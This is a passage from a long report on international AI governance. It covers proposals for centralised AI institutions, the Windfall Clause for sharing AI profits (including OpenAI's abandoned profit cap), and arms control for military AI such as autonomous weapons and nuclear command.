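A coordinator requires little of states because every existing body keeps its mandate, but for the same reason it can do little when two bodies disagree. A year later, three of the submission's seven authors, Cihon, Maas and Kemp, used the Environment Programme as a warning. No treaty body had to defer to the Programme when their work overlapped. The ozone treaties had encouraged manufacturers to replace ozone-depleting chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons, which are powerful greenhouse gases. This worsened the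 problem the climate treaties were meant to solve, and states took almost three decades to agree on a correction.

The UN panel published its report that June, and the report became the basis for the Secretary-General's 2020 digital roadmap, according to Digital Watch's *The UN High-Level Panel on Digital Cooperation*. It is hard to tell whether the submission made any difference. In an online discussion of the submission, the Cambridge centre's executive director described such open calls for evidence as noisy and a poor way to influence policy on controversial topics. The centre mostly used them to make uncontroversial recommendations and become known as a trustworthy source. That may be why Kemp and colleagues did not say whether their coordinator could overrule anyone.

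### What other regimes suggest about centralising

Cihon, Maas and Kemp drew six considerations from how centralised and fragmented regimes had performed in other fields. They did not assess a particular design.

Political power is one argument for a central body. WTO rules carry so much weight that negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade restrictions for fear of conflicting with them. The UN's Internet Governance Forum, by contrast, can discuss many online issues but has no mandate to negotiate agreements on them. Cihon and colleagues thought a powerful AI body could also act on forecasts before problems arose. However, their WTO example also shows that a central body can weaken the rules in a neighbouring field. The WTO's power also depended on its strongest member, the United States. In December 2019, two months before Cihon and colleagues presented their paper, the WTO's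 appeals body stopped hearing new cases because the United States had blocked the appointment of judges.

Cost is another argument for centralising. Environmental agreements have separate meetings, reports and secretariats, and poorer countries and campaign groups cannot keep up with them all. Separate AI bodies would also compete for the same scarce machine-learning experts. If companies can afford to attend every meeting and their critics cannot, companies will have more influence over the rules.

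One argument against a single AI organisation is that it could be slow to negotiate. The Kyoto climate protocol took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force. Under GATT, 19 countries took eight months to agree on a 26% tariff cut in 1947, while 125 parties took 91 months to agree on a 38% cut in the round that began in 1986. This comparison exaggerates the effect of having more members, because the later round also covered services and intellectual property. But talks on new technologies tend to be slow when a few states have much more at stake than the rest, or when companies know much more than governments, and both are true of AI.

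A central body may also be brittle once it exists. The International Labour Organization had great difficulty reforming its procedures in the 1990s. Lobbyists need to influence only one body, and critics accused companies of undue influence over the World Health Organization during the 2009 flu pandemic. A network fails completely only if all its members fail at once. Cihon and colleagues acknowledged that powerful interests can also capture a network by sending people to every forum, and thought good design could make a central body less brittle, for example with rules that expire unless members renew them.

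Fragmentation allows "forum shopping", in which states take an issue to whichever body is likely to give them the result they want. Rich countries resisted efforts to deal with intellectual property at the UN's trade and development conference, and moved it first to the World Intellectual Property Organization and then to the WTO, over the protests of developing countries. Campaigners against landmines used the same tactic when they left slow talks on conventional weapons and won a separate ban. Cihon and colleagues therefore thought forum shopping could help or hinder AI governance, though the United States led most of the successful examples.

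Cihon and colleagues were similarly undecided about coordination. The WTO keeps trade policy coherent, but it grew out of many separate agreements that took decades to come together. Some scholars prefer "polycentric" governance, in which many bodies try different policies and learn from each other. Cihon and colleagues were unsure that this would work for AI. Rules on computing power or data affect almost every use of the technology, so bodies that each regulate one use could easily interfere with each other.

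### Broad membership or deep obligations

The sixth consideration counts against centralising. Any agreement has to balance breadth (how many states join) against depth (how much it demands of them), because each further demand gives some state a reason to stay out. The negotiators of the 2015 Paris climate agreement expected the US Senate to reject binding targets. They settled for national pledges with few legal duties, which the president could accept without the Senate, but the United States later withdrew anyway.

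The trade-off between strong rules and wide membership is worst for a central body, because its main attraction is that it could apply strong rules to everyone. Cihon and colleagues thought such a body would probably have to either restrict its membership to "have teeth" or weaken its rules to gain wide participation. Dividing a subject into several smaller treaties can ease this trade-off. For example, a military power that would refuse a comprehensive treaty on autonomous weapons might still accept standards for testing them.

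For limits on the most capable AI, the number of members is a poor measure of how much a treaty covers. By the UN scientific panel's figures, a treaty between the United States and China alone would cover 90% of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers, far more than a treaty joined by every other country. The two countries would still need more members eventually, since developers could build their next data centres elsewhere. Wide membership matters much more for rules on how police forces use facial recognition, because every country has a police force.

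### When the conclusion would change

Cihon and colleagues left the question open. They thought a well-designed central body might be desirable if it covered a coherent set of issues and could adapt. But a bad one could be "a fate worse than fragmentation", because it could block better organisations, and a prominent failure could discredit later attempts. For the time being, they advised governments to watch how the existing bodies developed.

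They suggested asking whether those bodies contradict each other, whether they take steps to work together, and whether they fill gaps on their own initiative. Researchers could find out by surveying experts, mapping the links between organisations and using software to compare their documents. The case for a central body would be stronger if the results were bad and weaker if they were good.

This advice is sensible, but it sets no threshold or deadline for acting. Two governments could read the same survey and reach opposite conclusions, and a government that wanted no rules could recommend more monitoring indefinitely. Cihon and colleagues also admitted that the real obstacle might be geopolitical. States that led in autonomous weapons and cyberwarfare had broadly opposed new limits in those areas, and a new organisation would not remove their reasons.

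### A coalition of democracies or everyone

In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the US government, argued in *A Favorable International Technology Order* that the country could not compete with authoritarian rivals alone. It called for an Emerging Technology Coalition of "like-minded" nations. Members would coordinate technical standards, joint research, data-sharing, export controls and the screening of foreign investments. They would also fund technology for other countries that might otherwise buy digital infrastructure from China.

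A club like this has advantages. *International AI Institutions* observes that groups such as the G7 can often set policy sooner because their members already agree on much. Stix writes that states confident in their own approach might reasonably pool their efforts, and that others might later join to show support for that approach.

But the coalition's purpose was to win a competition. Its export controls might slow Chinese developers, but other countries would not learn from them whether those developers were testing their systems properly. If China saw the coalition as an attempt to hold it back, it would have more reason to race. The commission did not want to cut China off completely, and VentureBeat reported that it also recommended regular high-level talks with Beijing. A government can pursue both policies at once, but it is hard to reassure a rival while organising other countries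 against it.

The case for including poorer states depends more on whether rules will last. Erdélyi and Goldsmith warned that groups left out of international talks often block the results at home, which forces everyone to renegotiate. Stix feared that an institution full of Western members would drown out other regions' concerns. Countries might then join against their own interests because they would otherwise have no say. Poorer states can defend themselves better at the UN, where each has a vote and they can negotiate together. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, one of its researchers previously represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in AI negotiations at the UN.

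The right membership for an AI organisation depends on its task. The few states able to race to build advanced AI could limit that race among themselves, but they would have a much weaker claim to decide how everyone else uses AI.

### Purpose, geography and capacity

In 2021 Stix examined the practical choices facing founders of an AI institution, using a possible European AI agency as an example. The first choice is the agency's purpose. A coordinator would help national regulators apply the EU's AI Act consistently. An analyser might find that safety assessments were taking too long for some kinds of system. A developer would go further and draft policy, for instance by proposing systems to add to the Act's high-risk list. An investigator would check whether the organisations that certify AI products were doing their job.

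One agency could both write rules and investigate breaches. Officials who wrote a rule know what compliance looks like, which would help them investigate, but they may be slow to admit that the rule was a mistake. An investigator needs a legal right to see internal documents, because otherwise it depends on the goodwill of the organisations it is investigating.

Geography covers who the members are and where the institution has authority. Countries gain more from a shared body when a technology crosses borders, as self-driving cars do, than when one government uses a system in its own public services. Stix also noted that admitting or excluding a country can become a political provocation, intended or not.

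Stix used "capacity" to mean equipment and people. An institution that cannot run its own tests has to rely on others, often companies, to tell it what is technically possible, and they may slant their answers to serve their own interests. Outside experts can help, but the staff must know enough to ask the right questions. The founding countries of an international body will probably also expect jobs for their nationals, which can conflict with hiring the best-qualified people.

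Stix was more open to new institutions than Erdélyi and Goldsmith had become by 2020, and argued that building one could be quicker and cheaper than changing an old one. The European Commission created an AI Office in 2024, but put it inside the Commission, without the independence Stix had wanted for several of these roles.

### The overlapping bodies of 2026

AI governance is more crowded in 2026 than in 2020 and still has no central institution. The Atlantic Council's *Want AI you can trust?* lists the declaration from the first AI Safety Summit, the G7's Hiroshima process and code of conduct, and the OECD's work on its AI principles, and notes that new frameworks appear every few months. Brookings' *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* calls the field increasingly fragmented. The UN has added its scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a two-day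 meeting of governments, companies, academics and civil society that opened in Geneva in July 2026, according to Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026).

| Consideration | Direction in 2020 | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Political power | For centralising | No global body can stop a leading state or company from training a dangerous system |
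| Cost of taking part | For | Governments and campaigners have more forums to follow |
| Slowness and brittleness | Against | The UN panel wrote its first report in three months, but it only assesses evidence |
| Breadth and depth | Against | The Dialogue is open to every state, but states have not agreed on safeguards |
| Forum shopping | Depends on design | The United States blocked a G7 panel on AI, joined its weaker successor and voted against the UN panel's members |
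| Coordination | Depends on design | The Global Partnership on AI merged with the OECD's AI programme |

The results are mixed on the questions that Cihon and colleagues wanted governments to monitor. The various principles seldom contradict each other outright, partly because most are general and voluntary. The deeper disagreement is about authority. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) notes that governments and companies still disagree about the risks, which precautions AI needs and who should decide on them.

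Cooperation has improved somewhat. The UN panel drew on the International AI Safety Report, and the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) recommends that the Dialogue's new co-chairs use the panel's findings to plan their next meeting. But this is only a recommendation, and the two bodies could become less coordinated.

The existing bodies have done worst at filling gaps. In 2020, Cihon and colleagues named AI-enabled cyberwarfare and machines that outperform people at every task as problems that international law did not clearly cover. The UN panel can warn about a loss of control over AI, but it cannot set limits, and its mandate excludes military AI. By the 2020 paper's test, this strengthens the case for a body with more authority.

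The appointment of a purely advisory panel does not make an umbrella organisation much more likely. The United States opposed the appointment, so it would hardly accept a central regulator. A narrow agreement on training the most capable systems would need fewer signatures and would address the most serious gap. It could add members and duties over time, as GATT did, although GATT took almost half a century to become the WTO.

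## The Windfall Clause and the sharing of AI's benefits

The Windfall Clause depends only on companies, whereas most proposals for governing advanced AI depend on states reaching an agreement. O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) proposed in *The Windfall Clause* that AI firms sign a binding contract to give away part of their profits if those profits ever became a large share of the world economy. They defined a windfall as annual profits of roughly 1% or more of gross world product, the combined output of all countries, and found no firm that had ever earned so much. They worried that AI might leave many people unable to find work while most of the gains went to the shareholders of a few firms.

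### Signing before anyone knows who will win

A firm gives up little by promising to share a windfall that it will probably never earn. O'Keefe and colleagues imagined a firm in 2019 with a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060 onwards. Under their rates, it would then owe about $488 billion a year. At a 10% annual discount rate, those payments are worth about $65 billion in 2019, and the 1% chance reduces this to about $650 million. For comparison, Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate donor of 2015, gave $447 million in that year alone.

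O'Keefe and colleagues expected a firm to start benefiting as soon as it signed the clause, because it would gain goodwill, recruit idealistic researchers more easily and run less risk that a government would seize its assets.

The promise becomes far more expensive once a firm can foresee a windfall. If the same firm had a 50% chance of earning those profits in five years, the promise would cost it about $1.4 trillion, over 2,000 times as much. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore considered the project urgent. They also admitted that the firms most willing to sign may be those least likely to earn a windfall.

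### The rates, and who would pay in 2026

The report's illustrative schedule works like income tax, with each rate applying only to the profits inside its band.

| Annual profits as a share of gross world product | Share of the profits in this band that the firm gives away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) projects world output of about $126.3 trillion for 2026. A firm with profits of 2% of this, or $2.53 trillion, would owe nothing on the first $126 billion, 1% of the next $1.14 trillion ($11 billion), and 20% of the remaining $1.26 trillion ($253 billion). The total of $264 billion is a little over a tenth of its profits.

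The largest technology companies seem to have reached the first threshold already. Alphabet, Google's parent company, earned about $132 billion after tax in 2025, and the chipmaker Nvidia earned about $120 billion in its financial year to January 2026. The schedule uses profits before tax, which are higher, so both would probably owe something for 2026 unless their profits have fallen. In 2018 Apple, then the most profitable technology company, made profits equal to only about 0.06% of world output.

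The payments would still be small. A firm with profits of $160 billion would owe about $340 million. O'Keefe and colleagues included this low band to get firms used to paying and to let whoever distributed the money practise while little was at stake. The 20% rate starts at $1.26 trillion, roughly ten times what either company earned.

Specialist AI developers are much further from paying. Anthropic had an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to a filing cited in *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque 2026). A company could transform the economy and still owe nothing because it spent all its income on computing power. O'Keefe and colleagues considered using market value instead of profits, but then a firm might owe money in a year when it made a loss.

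### Whether the promise would be legal and enforceable

Directors of an American company have to act in its interest, so shareholders might sue over a promise to give away billions. Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, whose courts seldom second-guess business decisions but expect corporate gifts to be "reasonable". The courts use federal tax law as a guide, which lets a company deduct gifts of up to 10% of its taxable income, and payments under the Clause could exceed that limit.

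O'Keefe and colleagues argued that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost when the firm signs. They compared it to the share options that Facebook granted its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, in 2005, when the company was tiny. He later gained more than $5.3 billion from them before tax. That would have been absurd pay for 2005, but the options were reasonable because nobody could count on such a rise. The argument works only for firms that sign early, because a board that signed once a windfall looked likely would be giving away money its shareholders could expect to receive.

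Shareholders would probably have about three years to sue after a company signs the clause. Delaware courts are also reluctant to cancel a contract when doing so would harm an innocent third party, such as the charity waiting for the money. But no court has tested a contract like this one.

Enforcement is a harder problem, because a firm that owed large sums would be one of the most powerful organisations in the world. It might bribe officials or use its own AI to outmanoeuvre the other side's lawyers. O'Keefe and colleagues suggested choosing courts with a wide reach, making the firm pay the other side's legal fees and giving the recipients a stake in the firm. They also suggested giving the recipients access to any AI that could help the firm in court, but this relies on the cooperation of a firm that is already breaking its word.

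### Who would distribute the money

The other party to the contract would be a "distributor", and O'Keefe and colleagues sketched three possible ones. In a Global Wellbeing Windfall Fund, experts in fields such as public health would make the grants they expected to do the most good. A Windfall Trust would make every living person an equal beneficiary. An AI for Good Fund would pay teams to apply AI to the UN's development goals. Its board might include governments, AI firms, development experts and elected representatives.

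The $264 billion in the example above would give each of the world's 8.3 billion people about $32. Even a firm that earned 10% of world output would owe about $275 per person, far less than the $40,000 basic income that Bostrom and colleagues imagined. Experts could probably do more good by spending the money on, say, malaria prevention, which the charity evaluator GiveWell considered more cost-effective than cash grants.

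But those experts would control more money than many governments do. O'Keefe and colleagues would have several managers approve each grant and would limit how much any country could receive. An outside party would also have the right to sue managers who neglected the fund's purpose.

### Why not simply tax the windfall?

O'Keefe and colleagues accepted that taxes set by elected governments are more legitimate than private giving, and that firms might comply with them more reliably. They were willing to let a well-designed global tax replace the Clause, which would not stop any government from taxing a windfall.

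Their main argument for the Clause was that a national tax mostly benefits the country that collects it, and the firms likely to earn a windfall are in rich countries. They also thought a new tax would be hard to pass once a firm had enormous resources to lobby against it. Such a firm could attack the Clause too, but the Clause would already be in force.

Some economists think that taxing corporate profits discourages investment and makes everyone poorer in the long run. A commenter on *FHI Report*, an online summary of the proposal, gave the example of a project that returns 20% before tax but only 5% after a 25% corporate tax and a 50% payment under the Clause. The example uses the Clause's top rate, which applies only to profits above a tenth of world output. At the 20% rate, the project would return 11%. O'Keefe conceded that the Clause would discourage some innovation but thought its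 benefits probably outweighed this.

### Adding the Clause to a race

In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) asked whether the promise could also make an AI race safer. They added it to the model from *Racing to the Precipice*, in which competing teams cut safety to improve their chances of winning. In their version, the winner gives away a fixed share of the prize. They also added a measure of how much firms object to where the money goes, called "donation enmity". At 0, firms value the donations as much as winning the prize themselves, and at 1, they consider the donations no better than a disaster. The Clause takes effect only if every competitor signs.

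If the winner has to give everything away, winning is worth no more than losing, so no firm gains by cutting safety and the risk of disaster falls to zero. Each firm receives a guaranteed payoff of 1 minus its donation enmity, and it signs the clause if this is at least as much as it would expect from an ordinary race.

Suppose two firms have an enmity of 0.5 towards each other, with µ = 2. They do not know their capabilities when they decide whether to sign, but all capabilities become public before the race. Without the Clause, the risk of disaster is 23% and each firm expects a payoff of 0.58. Both firms therefore sign if their donation enmity is no more than 0.42. The formulas in Bova and colleagues give these results for other races:

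| Race (µ = 2) | Risk of disaster without the Clause | Expected payoff without it | Highest donation enmity at which firms sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two firms, enmity 0.5 | 23% | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Two firms, enmity 1 | 42% | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| Five firms, enmity 0.5 | 45% | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Five firms, enmity 1 | 67% | 0.07 | 0.93 |

Firms are more willing to sign in a more dangerous race because they have less to lose by giving up the prize. With five firms and an enmity of 0.5, they may sign even if they would rather see a rival keep the profits than see the donations made. Bova and colleagues warned policymakers not to make a race more dangerous to encourage signing, since the firms might still fail to agree.

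The safety gain depends on a very large pledge. Under the 2020 schedule, a firm earning 2% of world output would give away about a tenth of its profits. In the first race in the table, with a donation enmity of 0.4, a pledge of that size would lower the risk of disaster only from 23% to 22%.

A smaller pledge can be enough if firms wait until they know each other's capabilities. If the leader would otherwise choose a safety level of 0.6 and donation enmity is 0.4, a pledge of about 53% would make full safety its best choice and raise its payoff from 0.6 to 0.79.

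Bova and colleagues concluded that firms that signed early would have no reason to leave later. Their formulas support this only when the race turns out to be close. In the first race in the table, the leader is far enough ahead to take full precautions without the Clause about 56% of the time, and it would then prefer to leave and keep its profits. The race would still be safe, but everyone else would lose the money. The contract therefore has to bind a firm even when the firm would gain by breaking it.

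### Ways out of the promise

A firm might try to avoid paying by booking its profits in a subsidiary that had not signed the clause, so O'Keefe and colleagues would count the profits of the whole corporate group, wherever it earned them. Paying the money to shareholders first would be illegal, since American companies have to allow for their debts before they pay dividends. Selling the AI to a company that had not signed would not help the firm much either, because the sale price would count as profit.

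Moving abroad would not cancel the contract, although courts in the new country might decline to enforce it.

Stopping investors from favouring firms that never signed would be harder. O'Keefe and colleagues suggested that signatories could pay in shares instead of cash, and could sell new investors shares with a prior claim on the windfall. The commenter on *FHI Report*, who had worked as an equity analyst, replied that paying in shares costs existing owners as much as paying in cash. Exempting new shares altogether would attract investors, but a start-up could then issue so many that the Clause covered only about 1% of the company. O'Keefe said that later feedback favoured creating a special class of shares at signing, when they would be worth very little, and holding them in trust.

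Companies have kept some earlier promises of this kind. Google announced in 2004 that it would devote about 1% of its equity and profits to its foundation, and did so the following year. In 1946 Union Minière, which had made huge profits from uranium in the Belgian Congo, offered the colonial government a large cheque for social welfare. The governor turned it down to avoid drawing attention to the size of the profits.

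### How OpenAI's cap disappeared

OpenAI's promise was the closest to the Windfall Clause. In March 2019, the company announced that its first outside investors could earn at most 100 times what they had put in, and that everything beyond the caps would belong to the nonprofit that controlled the company (OpenAI, 2019). OpenAI negotiated each investor's cap separately and expected later caps to be lower. It warned that it might change the arrangement "as the world changes".

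According to the online post *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*, news outlets reported in 2023 that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025, doubling in about four years. In May 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that it would drop the caps and give everyone ordinary shares. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the caps had made sense when a single company seemed likely to dominate AI, but no longer did with many strong competitors.

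This reasoning is odd because a cap on extreme profits costs investors little if no company is likely to earn them, which was the whole argument for signing a Windfall Clause. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Why our structure must evolve to advance our mission*, gave the more convincing reason that ordinary shares would let the company raise money on conventional terms. That supports the worry that investors will prefer firms without such promises.

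The company completed the change in October 2025. Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, valued the nonprofit's shares at about $130 billion, roughly 26% of the company. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, would receive a larger stake if the company reached a certain valuation.

The Foundation gained money it could use sooner and gave up most of the windfall. Suppose the old caps had let investors and staff take $1 trillion in total. If the company eventually produced $1.2 trillion for its owners, the Foundation would have received $200 billion under the caps and would receive $312 billion with its 26% stake. At $5 trillion, it would have received $4 trillion under the caps but would receive $1.3 trillion with the stake.

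OpenAI could make this change partly because the main beneficiary of the cap was a nonprofit run by OpenAI's own board. Public officials provided some outside control. According to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), the state negotiated concessions to keep charitable assets committed to their intended purpose. A Windfall Clause would be harder to rewrite if the distributor were independent of the firm and had to consent to any change.

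Lévesque compared the corporate structures of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and found that all three ultimately favour profit when it conflicts with their mission. No leading AI company seems to have signed a Windfall Clause.

### Private donors and public questions

The OpenAI Foundation is also an example of a company's own nonprofit distributing the money. The Foundation itself, rather than a public body, chose to begin with a $25 billion commitment to two worthwhile causes, health and making society more resilient to AI. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critical assessment, found that all but two of the Foundation's 11 board members also sat on the company's board.

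The OpenAI Foundation has been slow to start spending. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reports that it made about $41 million in grants in 2025. 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026) adds that the Foundation approved $1 billion in grant commitments over the most recent eight months of 2026.

O'Keefe and colleagues had anticipated the problem of legitimacy. They suggested that the public could elect some of the people who distribute a windfall, or that international organisations could influence the spending. Either would give outsiders more say than OpenAI's arrangement does, but might make firms less willing to sign the clause.

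### Money, access and a say

Even if the money were distributed fairly, the Clause would share only money. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledged that it would leave control of advanced AI in private hands. They considered a fund that would buy shares in AI companies and give everyone in the world a vote, but a company's directors could limit the fund's stake with a "poison pill", a takeover defence that commonly stops anyone from buying more than 10% or 15% of the shares. At some firms, including Alphabet, the founders' special shares would prevent outsiders from gaining control at any price.

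Later work has taken a broader view of what countries might share. In 2025 researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, where the Clause originated, distinguished between sharing money, access to AI systems, and the resources needed to build them, such as computing power, which serve different aims. Cheap access to an American model might help a poor country's economy grow while making it more dependent on the United States. Having its own computing power would make the country more independent, but could also help more developers build dangerous systems. The same problem arises when a leading state shares technology as a reward for restraint.

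In his 2025 letter, Altman treated access as the main benefit, and described putting AI tools in everyone's hands as one of the most direct ways for OpenAI to fulfil its mission. Access helps people long before any company earns a windfall. But customers have no right to keep the service, and Leicht's account of the United States cutting its allies off from Fable 5 suggests how quickly even friendly countries could lose it.

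Poorer countries have reason to care about all three kinds of sharing now. In October 2026, the IMF found that the AI boom and high energy costs were widening economic divides, according to Fortune's *Just 32 countries account for 95% of global economic growth, IMF warns* (2026). The Clause would do nothing about this until a firm's profits passed the thresholds, and very little until they reached 1% of world output. Countries that want help sooner, or a say in how companies develop AI, would have to negotiate for it separately.

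## Arms control and confidence-building for military AI

In 2014, members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, met in Geneva for their first talks on lethal autonomous weapons. These weapons can choose and attack targets without a person approving each attack. Armies were close to using them, while some scholars were planning for AI that nobody had built yet.

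### The talks in Geneva

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental groups, had formed a year earlier to demand a ban. It argued that a machine should never decide to kill a person, and that courts would struggle to hold anyone responsible when a machine killed the wrong person. Several major military powers resisted. The United States argued that existing laws of war were enough and that more accurate weapons might spare civilians. Russia considered new rules premature. China said in 2018 that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but its definition was so narrow that few planned weapons would have met it.

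The CCW decides by consensus, so any of its 128 members can block a decision. A formal group of government experts first met in 2017, and the members endorsed eleven non-binding principles in 2019. In 2023 they asked the experts to draft elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). This wording left open whether the instrument would be binding. The Dutch chair wrote a "rolling text" and revised it from session to session. In September 2025, 42 countries called it a sufficient basis for negotiations. By September 2026, more than 70 countries did.

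Supporters of new rules did better in the UN General Assembly, which votes by majority. In December 2024 the Assembly voted 166 to 3 for more talks on autonomous weapons, with Russia among those opposed.

### Three lessons from nuclear weapons

Maas (2019), in *How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence?*, drew three lessons from the control of nuclear weapons.

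One argument is that states can slow the spread of a weapon by building a norm against it into their institutions. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but the number has stayed well below that. Sweden could have built a bomb, but it gave up its programme and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The norm was not the only restraint, though, because a bomb needs materials that suppliers can withhold. Autonomous weapons don't need such materials, and Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, points out in NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) that individuals and criminal groups can buy or even build them. A norm might still restrain armies, which usually care more about their reputation than criminals do.

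Maas also argued that "epistemic communities", networks of experts with a shared understanding of a problem, can start arms control. In the early 1960s, American strategists and scientists concluded that missile defences would worsen the arms race, because each side would build more missiles to get through them. They discussed this with Soviet colleagues at the Pugwash conferences, meetings between scientists from both blocs. In 1967 the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, made the argument to the Soviet premier, who was unconvinced because he saw nothing wrong with defending one's own country. Five years later the two governments signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Missile defences were also expensive and unreliable, so it is hard to tell how much the experts contributed.

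Thousands of AI researchers signed an open letter in 2015 calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026), of Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, want researchers to go further and take a leading role in studying how to define and verify limits. They report that prominent AI companies have partnered with defence contractors, which may make it harder for those companies' researchers to speak for a community of independent experts.

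The third lesson is that some accidents are likely in a system whose parts interact quickly and in complicated ways, however careful the staff are. The sociologist Charles Perrow called these "normal accidents". In November 1979 a training program made American warning screens show a massive Soviet attack. The following June a faulty computer chip caused more false alarms. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, decided that the report was wrong, partly because a real attack would have involved far more missiles.

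Petrov, whose decision is often used as an argument for human supervision, had some time and an independent reason to doubt the machine. Other supervisors may have neither. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, an American Patriot battery classified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile. The battery's crew trusted the system and fired, killing both airmen in the jet.

Maas concluded that for many military uses of AI, assurances of "meaningful human control" are largely inadequate. This is a problem for the campaign against autonomous weapons, whose central demand is human control. A person required by treaty to approve each attack could still approve the software's mistakes, so the treaty would also need to address how much time and information that person must have.

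### Which weapons states have given up

Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, looked beyond nuclear weapons. They studied attempts to control weapons from ancient rules against poisoned arrows to the modern bans on landmines and cluster munitions. They counted an attempt as successful if it restrained what states developed, built, deployed or used. A treaty that everyone signed and then ignored was a failure, and an unspoken understanding that held was a success. Most successes were partial or temporary. Examples from their history include:

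| Attempt | Result | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Papal bans on the crossbow, 1097 and 1139 | Failed within decades | The weapon was too useful |
| Early 20th-century limits on submarines and on bombing cities | Collapsed in wartime | The rules were hard to follow in combat |
| Bans on chemical weapons | Mostly successful | Suffering and fear of retaliation outweighed a modest military advantage |
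| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Successful for a time | Only two countries had to agree, and satellites could check |
| Ban on permanently blinding lasers | Successful so far | Armies may still use lasers that dazzle temporarily |

Scharre and Lamberth explained these results with two broad factors. The first, the desirability of control, depends on how states weigh a weapon's military value against its "horribleness", which includes needless suffering, harm to civilians and the danger of destabilising a crisis. Nuclear weapons are more horrible than gas, but their military value is so great that no treaty has led the countries that rely on them to disarm.

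The feasibility of arms control depends on whether the rule is clear, armies can follow it in practice and states can see what others are doing, and on how many countries have to agree. Earlier success also helps. For example, the 1997 landmine ban probably made the 2008 ban on cluster munitions easier to achieve.

According to Scharre and Lamberth, whether an agreement is legally binding seems to have little or no effect on whether states show restraint, and fear of reprisal matters much more. Early in the Second World War, Hitler held back from bombing British cities because he expected Britain to respond in kind, whereas Syria's Bashar al-Assad used gas on people who could not retaliate.

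Rules about new weapons are also risky because nobody knows how the technology will develop. In 1899, states banned projectiles filled with poison gas, but the ban did not cover the canisters from which Germany released gas in the First World War. Scharre and Lamberth therefore suggest that early bans should focus on what a weapon is meant to do, as the ban on blinding lasers does, and avoid technical details.

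Their evidence has a weakness common in historical studies. They drew their factors from the same cases the factors are supposed to explain, and there are enough factors to account for almost any result. They found that simple rules usually work better, but the complicated US-Soviet missile treaties also worked for a while, which they attribute partly to there being only two parties. This is plausible, but it makes the test more useful as a checklist than as a way to predict whether a new treaty will succeed.

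### Applying the test to drones and nuclear command

The test gives very different results for drones that hunt individuals and systems that could order a nuclear launch, two military uses of AI that worry many people.

| Question | Drones that hunt people | AI that could order a nuclear launch |
|---|---|---|
| How useful is it to armies? | Very, and increasingly so | Little, unless a state fears losing its leaders in a first strike |
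| How horrible is it? | Could kill civilians on a large scale | Could start a nuclear war by mistake |
| Is there a clear rule? | Not yet, because autonomy is a matter of degree | Yes: a person decides |
| Can rivals see compliance? | Hardly, because it depends on software | Hardly |
| How many countries must agree? | Many, and armed groups may ignore them | Nine |

A drone that finds its own targets can look exactly like one that a soldier steers, which makes a ban on autonomous drones hard to verify. Scharre and Lamberth suggested that states could instead ban all small armed drones, whatever their software. Cold War treaties similarly banned whole classes of missiles, including those without nuclear warheads, because inspectors could see a missile more easily than what was inside it.

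This would be much harder to agree on now than in 2022, because armies in Ukraine, Sudan and elsewhere have come to rely on armed drones. A narrower ban might cover only weapons that attack people without human approval. Since 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross has called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose effects nobody can predict. Under the narrower ban, armies could keep autonomous weapons that target missiles or vehicles, much as the ban on blinding lasers let them keep lasers that dazzle. But a dazzling laser is a different device from a blinding one, whereas a software update might turn an anti-vehicle drone into one that targets people. The ban would therefore depend on new ways to prove that a person had controlled an attack.

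A ban on automated nuclear launch is also hard to verify, but it may be partly self-enforcing, because a government has good reason not to let software start a nuclear war, whatever its rivals do. The main exception is a government that fears a surprise attack on its leaders and wants to guarantee retaliation. The Soviet Union built a partly automated system, Perimeter, for this purpose, although it seems to have left the last step to officers in a bunker.

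A rule that a person must decide also covers only the end of the process. Fujimoto and Benz describe an American plan, the Joint All-Domain Command and Control strategy, in which AI would help analyse information from every branch of the armed forces and speed up commanders' decisions. One of its aims is to include nuclear command and communications. A president might then have a few minutes to decide, using a summary written largely by AI, which is the situation Maas warns about in the third lesson.

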